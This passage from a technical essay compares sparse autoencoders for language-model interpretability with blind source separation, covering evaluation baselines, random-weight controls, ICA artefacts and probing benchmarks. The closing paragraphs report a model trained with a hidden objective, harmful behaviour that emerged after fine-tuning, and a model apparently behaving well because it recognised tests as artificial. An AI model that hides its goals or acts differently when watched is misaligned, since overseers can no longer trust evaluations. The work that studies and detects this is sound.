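| Averaged over about 2 tokens | 0.85 | 0.60 | 66% |
| Averaged over about 10 tokens | 0.91 | 0.64 | 33% |
| Averaged over about 100 tokens | 0.87 | 0.65 | 12% |
| Persistent SAE | 0.83 | 0.80 | 73% |

With all latents available, an average over 10 tokens beat shorter and longer averages, as expected from the trade-off. It also beat the Persistent SAE, so a researcher who only wants to know the subject could average the latents of an existing SAE. But the averaged code reconstructs single tokens badly, even with a refitted decoder. The Persistent SAE avoids this loss and concentrates the subject information in its slowest latents. Its 1 per cent result used those latents, whereas the other rows used a random 1 per cent.

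The turn-averaged SAE lost even more detail. On single tokens, its squared error was 1.80 times the average squared length of an activation, so outputting zero would have been more accurate. Der and colleagues largely solved this with a nested SAE, in which half the latents also had to reconstruct the average. Its error on single tokens was 0.167, compared with 0.162 for an ordinary SAE.

Memory also makes a latent harder to interpret. In a Persistent SAE with λ = 0.9, 35 per cent of a latent's value remains after ten tokens, even if the model has dropped the information. A high value may therefore reflect earlier activations rather than the current one. Temporal SAEs avoid this problem because their encoder reads only one activation at a time. Bhalla and colleagues saw some Temporal SAE latents stay active after a text switched to an unrelated passage, so the cause had to be in the activations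 themselves, although the latents may have been responding to something broader than their labels suggested.

### Data and models that change after training

A dictionary can also become outdated when people use it on new text or a developer changes the model. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) compared SAEs trained on base models, which have only learned to predict text, with SAEs trained on the chat models made from them. For Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base model's SAE worked almost as well on the chat model as the chat model's own SAE. It did not for Gemma v1 2B, whose base and chat versions had unusually different weights.

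These comparisons left out unusually large activations, mostly on the first token of a text or on line breaks. They made up less than 1 per cent of activations, but the SAEs reconstructed them so badly that the errors spread to later computations. On Mistral-7B, Kissane and colleagues fixed this by training the base SAE further on the chat model's activations, using 5 million tokens of general text. The result was about as good as a new SAE trained on 800 million tokens. An adaptive filter also handles change by correcting its old weights instead of starting again. Kissane and colleagues did not check whether the latents kept their meanings.

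For the Mistral SAEs, changing the kind of text reduced reconstruction quality more than changing the model did. Both the base SAE and the chat SAE reconstructed instructions and the chat model's answers less well than the general text they were trained on, but the base SAE still did about as well as the chat SAE.

Pruning, which removes some of a model's weights so that it needs less compute to run, also tests whether an existing SAE still fits after a model changes. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied existing Gemma Scope SAEs to pruned models. On Gemma 2 2B, the SAEs left 26.7 per cent of the variance unexplained before pruning. Removing 30 per cent of the weights raised this to 28.3 per cent with Wanda, a method that takes account of the activations each weight multiplies, and to 36.9 per cent with a method that removes the smallest weights regardless of their inputs. How well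 an SAE still fits therefore depends on the kind of change as well as its size.

A different model has a different activation space, so the old atoms cannot be used there directly. In source separation terms, the sources may be the same while the mixing matrix has changed. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching* (2025) fits an affine map, a linear transformation plus an offset, between the activations of a small model and a large one. Initializing the larger model's SAE with weights transferred through this map could halve the compute needed to train it.

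*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained a single set of latents for four models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and atoms, but a given latent, such as latent 500, is meant to represent the same feature in all four. The shared latents explained 96.6 per cent as much variance as separate SAEs did. When active latents were selected separately for each model, their strengths were 1.8 times as strongly correlated between models as those of separate SAEs whose latents were matched after training.

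Some of this agreement comes from the loss, which requires each model's code to reconstruct the other models' activations as well as its own. But the loss contains no information about what the latents mean, and their descriptions still carried over between models. Ognev and colleagues could also add a new model by freezing the shared latents and training only the new model's encoder, atoms and offsets. This reconstructed the new model's activations nearly as well as a dedicated SAE did. The latents don't have to be relabelled, but a frozen set has no latent for a feature that only the new model represents.

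## Testing whether recovered components are real

Engineers can test a voice-separation algorithm on voices they have mixed themselves. They record each speaker alone, add the recordings together, run the algorithm on the sum and compare its outputs with the originals. If they record all the speakers in the same room with the same microphones, the mixture also has realistic echoes.

### Scores in decibels

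The usual scores come from Vincent, Gribonval and Févotte (2006), in *Performance Measurement in Blind Audio Source Separation*. They split each output of an algorithm into four parts:

output = target + interference + noise + artefacts

The target is the part of the recovered signal that matches the true source. Interference is the part that the other sources can explain, and noise is the part that sensor noise can explain. Artefacts are whatever remains, such as the burbling sounds that some algorithms add. Each score is a ratio of powers in decibels, where 10 decibels means a factor of 10 and 20 decibels a factor of 100.

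Suppose that two uncorrelated voices each have a power of 1, and that an algorithm's estimate of the first is 0.9s₁ + 0.1s₂ + 0.2a, where a is a burble of power 1 that resembles neither voice. The powers of the three parts are 0.81, 0.01 and 0.04:

| Score | Ratio of powers | Decibels |
|---|---|---|
| Target to interference | 0.81/0.01 | 19.1 |
| Both voices to artefacts | 0.82/0.04 | 13.1 |
| Target to all errors | 0.81/0.05 | 12.1 |

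Vincent and his co-authors wanted separate scores because many methods for the overcomplete case leave little interference but many artefacts, which listeners often find more annoying than the interference.

Researchers also have to choose which differences from the original signal a score should ignore. If it ignores only differences in volume, a muffled copy of a voice loses points. If it also ignores filtering, the same copy can score perfectly, which may be acceptable for speech but not for music, where filtering changes the sound of the instruments. *SDR* (2018) criticises how researchers have used the standard software for these scores. Gupta et al. (2015), in *On the Perceptual Relevance of Objective Source Separation Measures for Singing*, cite correlations of only 0.3 to 0.7 between such scores and listeners' judgments.

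Even imperfect scores let different groups compare their algorithms on the same recordings. Public campaigns ran such comparisons from 2007. *The Signal Separation Evaluation Campaign (2007-2010)* reports that they grew from one dataset to nine and from 15 submissions to 34. *The 2018 Signal Separation Evaluation Campaign* (Stöter, Liutkus and Ito, 2018) describes a later round.

### Substitutes for known sources

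Nobody can record a language model's features one at a time. Makelov and colleagues point out that evaluations of SAEs therefore rely on indirect measures, whose connection to the model's true features is only conjectural. Four are common:

- Reconstruction: how much of the variance in the activations the SAE explains.
- Labels: whether a person or a language model can describe a latent well enough to predict when it is active.
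- Sparse probing: whether one or a few latents can detect a known property.
- Editing: whether changing some latents changes one fact in the model's output, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

A component can score well on some of these measures even if it is an artifact of the method. ICA users had encountered this problem by the late 1990s.

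### Spikes and bumps

In 1999 Hyvärinen, Jaakko Särelä and Ricardo Vigário made 500 mixtures of three artificial signals, each 500 samples long, and added a little noise. ICA recovered all three signals when they reduced the mixtures to three dimensions before running it, but when they kept 400 dimensions, it returned signals that were almost zero except for one tall spike.

The spikes appear because a direction can single out one data point. After whitening to m dimensions, a typical point is √m from the centre, so an output that points straight at it has the value √m there. With T data points, this value alone adds m²/T to the average of y⁴, which ICA based on kurtosis tries to make large:

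| Dimensions | Data points | Contribution of one spike |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 500 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 500 | 5 |
| 400 | 500 | 320 |
| 768 | 1,000 | 590 |
| 768 | 1,000,000 | 0.6 |

A sparse Laplace source has an excess kurtosis of only 3, which a meaningless spike easily exceeds in the third row. The last two rows use the dimensions of GPT-2 Small and two of the sample sizes that Liu and Han tried. With 1,000 activations, the components ICA converged on could have been spikes. With a million, a typical activation can no longer produce a convincing spike, but one unusually far from the centre still could.

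Hyvärinen and his co-authors then smoothed the mixtures with a moving average over 10 samples and kept 50 dimensions. ICA had found noisy but recognisable versions of the signals with 50 dimensions and no smoothing, but now it returned only broad bumps. Neighbouring samples had become so similar that the 500 samples carried about as much information as 50 separate ones.

Särelä and Vigário (2003), in *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA*, demonstrated both effects on magnetic recordings of the brain and on artificial signals. More data or less noise helps against spikes. They considered bumps a worse problem, with no solution within the strict ICA model when slow fluctuations dominate the data.

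One precaution is to run the method on data that cannot contain the sources. Ylipaavalniemi, Mattila and colleagues (2006), in *Brains and phantoms*, applied ICA to brain scans and to scans of a phantom, an inanimate object scanned in place of a person. Any component in the phantom's scans must come from the scanner or the analysis.

### Dictionaries without training

Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, asked whether image classifiers that used sparse codes benefited from the learned dictionary or from the encoder. They combined several dictionaries of 1,600 atoms with several encoders, and trained a simple classifier on each set of codes. One dictionary consisted of small image patches drawn at random from the training data, and another of pure random noise. The accuracies on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs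 in ten classes, were:

| Dictionary | Codes from a search | Codes from a soft threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 74.0% | 73.2% |
| Random image patches | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 76.5% | 76.7% |
| Sparse coding | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, 10 active atoms | 79.0% | 79.4% |

The soft threshold works in one pass, like an SAE's encoder. With it, untrained patches came within 1.3 percentage points of the best dictionary and beat the sparse autoencoder. On photographs of toys against cluttered backgrounds, patches combined with a search reached 95.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 94.1 per cent for a dictionary learned by sparse coding.

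Random patches contain the edges and colours of real images, so they are not arbitrary directions, and dictionaries of pure noise did clearly worse on CIFAR-10. But classification accuracy could not show which dictionary was right, because very different dictionaries scored almost the same. Sparse probing of language models is a similar test.

### Transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the equivalent of a phantom scan on language models. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers that matched the mean and variance of each weight matrix. These randomized models had learned nothing, so the latents of SAEs trained on them could not represent learned computation. As a control, they also fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, which removed even the connection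 between a token and its vector.

Label scores for 100 latents from each SAE were similar for the trained and randomised models, and both were far above those for the control. Reconstruction was also broadly similar for the trained and randomised models.

Heap and colleagues suggest one reason for this, which is easy to express in terms of source separation. Suppose that the vectors entering a layer are already a sparse mixture, x = Dz. If the layer multiplies them by a random matrix W, the result is

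Wx = (WD)z

The mixing matrix has changed, but the sources z are the same. An SAE could correctly recover sources that were already in the text, such as the identity of each word. Its latents would then be real, but they would not be evidence of what the model had learned.

Heap and colleagues did find one difference between the trained and randomised models when they measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens. In trained models, this spread increased from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In randomised models, latents mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A good label score is therefore weak evidence that a latent is real if the latent detects a particular word. It is stronger evidence if the latent responds to many different words with a common meaning, because randomised models seem to produce few latents of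 that kind.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues returned to the engineers' approach of mixing known sources. They built artificial activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true values. All features were equally frequent in one version, while in the other their frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 activations to 1 in 300,000, to resemble the long tail of rare features in real models.

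| SAE | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

The three unsuccessful designs nevertheless explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the first version and 71 per cent in the second. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good reconstruction does not show that an SAE has found the true features.

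This was a very hard test. The formula for sparse recovery, k ln(m/k), gives 20 ln 160, or about 101 dimensions, and the activations had 100. In practice search needs about twice that many, so it would probably do poorly here even with the true dictionary. An SAE's one-pass encoder would do worse, because the cross-talk on each feature has a standard deviation of √(20/100), or about 0.45, compared with a typical signal of 1.

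That difficulty does not explain why three designs failed in the first version, since the TopK SAE found nearly every feature in the same kind of data. Training can average over many activations, so an SAE can learn accurate atoms even when it cannot decode each activation reliably. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter limit on the number of active latents.

The difficulty helps explain why the wrong atoms reconstructed so well. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest to a given activation typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, so it accounts for about 12 per cent of the activation's squared length. If matching pursuit removed that share of the remaining squared length at each of 20 steps, only about a tenth would be left. A random dictionary with a good search could therefore explain about 90 per cent of the variance, more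 than these trained SAEs did, so explaining 71 per cent in this setting is poor evidence that the recovered components are real.

SAEs on real models may have more dimensions to spare. The Gemma SAEs in the same paper have 73,728 latents, 160 of them active, in a 2,304-dimensional space. The formula requires about 980 dimensions, less than half of those available. But this comparison assumes that Gemma has about as many features as the SAE has latents, and nobody knows whether it does.

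The recovery rates in the second version also understate how useful the SAEs are for some purposes. With this spread of frequencies, the most frequent 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all feature activity, and the most frequent 43 per cent for nearly 99 per cent. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively frequent features, so they captured much of a typical activation but would be of little use for finding a rare feature.

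### Frozen encoders and decoders

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while restricting what the SAEs could learn. One version had a frozen decoder, so its atoms kept their random starting directions. Another had a frozen encoder, so each latent computed a weighted sum with fixed random weights. In a third, the soft-frozen version, the atoms could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions.

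The paper's main comparison is between the soft-frozen version and a fully trained SAE:

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label accuracy | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing accuracy | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing score | 0.72 | 0.73 |

"Soft-frozen" atoms are much less random than the name suggests. An atom that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction can still turn by up to 37 degrees. That is enough to give it a similarity of 0.6 with almost any feature, whereas a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder is also fully trained, so the soft-frozen SAE is not a random baseline. Its results do show that an SAE can do well without moving its atoms far, which may help to explain why different random seeds produce different latents.

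The fully frozen versions are better baselines if we choose the right one for each measure. Label accuracy and sparse probing depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, so an SAE with random atoms and a trained encoder can legitimately do well on them. The right baseline for both is the SAE with a frozen encoder. Only about 30 per cent of its latents had a label accuracy above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90. In sparse probing with a single latent, the frozen-encoder SAE scored 0.65 and the trained SAE scored 0.70.

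Reconstruction and editing also use the atoms, so the frozen decoder is a suitable baseline for both. The trained SAE did better on each. It explained 85 per cent of the variance, compared with 58 per cent for the frozen decoder, and its editing score was 0.72 to 0.74, compared with 0.57 to 0.62.

Sparse probing was the least informative test. Guessing scores 0.50, so the random encoder achieved three quarters of the trained SAE's advantage over chance. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a given concept by accident. They say their results criticize how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves, and propose requiring any new design to beat these baselines.

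### Probes and prompts

Researchers can also judge SAEs by whether they help with tasks people already want to do. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, they selected the latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on those. They compared these classifiers with others, including ordinary logistic regression, that used the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B.

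Kantamneni and colleagues measured whether adding SAEs to the available methods improved test performance for a hypothetical practitioner who chooses whichever method does best on validation data. Picking the best of many SAEs after seeing the test results would have favoured SAEs unfairly. With plenty of data, the practitioner chose an SAE in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAEs slightly lowered average performance.

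That is unsurprising, since the latents contain no information that is missing from the activations. SAEs gave no consistent advantage with as few as two training examples, with very unequal classes or with wrong labels in the training data. The results with scarce data are the strongest evidence against SAEs here, because that is where they should help most. If one latent already represents the concept, a few examples might be enough to identify it, while an ordinary probe has to learn thousands of weights. However, picking the right latent out of 16,000 or more from a few examples is also error-prone. SAEs also tended to generalise worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, such as when they were in another language.

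In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result on a safety task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Simple linear probes generalised to new kinds of request better than probes on SAE latents. The team said it would give basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering Gemma 2 models in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts for each task from the published labels of SAE latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. To score steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read as fluent English. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that got 0 on any of them scored 0 overall. Prompting worked best for steering, followed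 by fine-tuning. The difference of means was among the best methods for detection, and SAEs were not competitive at either task.

The labels may explain part of the failure. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) matched latents to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and required each latent to have a measurable effect on the model's output. Steering with these latents came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but did worse than prompting. The procedure needs labelled data and keeps only the 50 best matches for each site and layer, so the result shows that some latents steer well but is weak evidence about a typical latent.

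Latents may still be real even if they do poorly on these tasks. In the two-microphone problem, someone with recordings of only the first speaker could train a filter that beats ICA, even if ICA had found the right sources. The comparisons do show that SAEs are rarely the best tool when people know what they are looking for and have examples of it.

### Checking against known answers

Makelov and colleagues came closer to having a known mixture inside a real model. They gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which it should complete with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already worked out how the model does this. It keeps track of the two names and their order, so Makelov and colleagues knew which properties mattered to the model as well as to human readers.

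They built a supervised dictionary for these properties. For example, the atom for "Mary is the answer" was the average activation over sentences with that answer minus the average over all sentences. They then tested whether SAEs could match this dictionary at reconstructing what the model needed for the task and at changing one property without disturbing the others. Some SAEs trained on such sentences changed the properties about as well as the supervised dictionary. This is better evidence than a good label, because the SAEs received no information about the properties and the test measured changes in the model's answers. But the test covers only one narrow task, and preparing such a test takes considerable work.

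Kantamneni and colleagues mention a few other successes. In 2024, for example, Adam Karvonen and colleagues used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text, and did better than the baselines when labelled data were scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues caution that each study examined a single example and that some used weaker baselines than others.

SAEs have a clearer advantage when nobody knows what to look for, because a probe or a difference of means needs examples of the concept. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, using SAEs among other tools. Because the researchers had planted the objective, they could check the answers, as organisers of a separation campaign can. But the successful teams could also search the training data,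 so their success can't be attributed to SAEs alone.

A few months later, OpenAI researchers studied why GPT-4o became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on narrow sets of bad answers. They compared SAE latents before and after fine-tuning and found one associated with toxic characters in fiction and quotations. Strengthening it in the original model produced harmful answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned model reduced them. A difference of means might have steered the model equally well, but it would not have provided example texts to help researchers infer what had changed.

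Leading laboratories have since used SAEs mainly for this kind of exploration. In its autumn 2025 safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic compared SAE features at different stages of training. Some of the features that grew most responded to fake or suspicious content, and suppressing such features made the model misbehave more often in some tests. This suggested that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests as artificial. Developers also continue to publish SAEs for other researchers. Liu and Han list Google's Gemma Scope and a 2026 collection for Alibaba's Qwen models.
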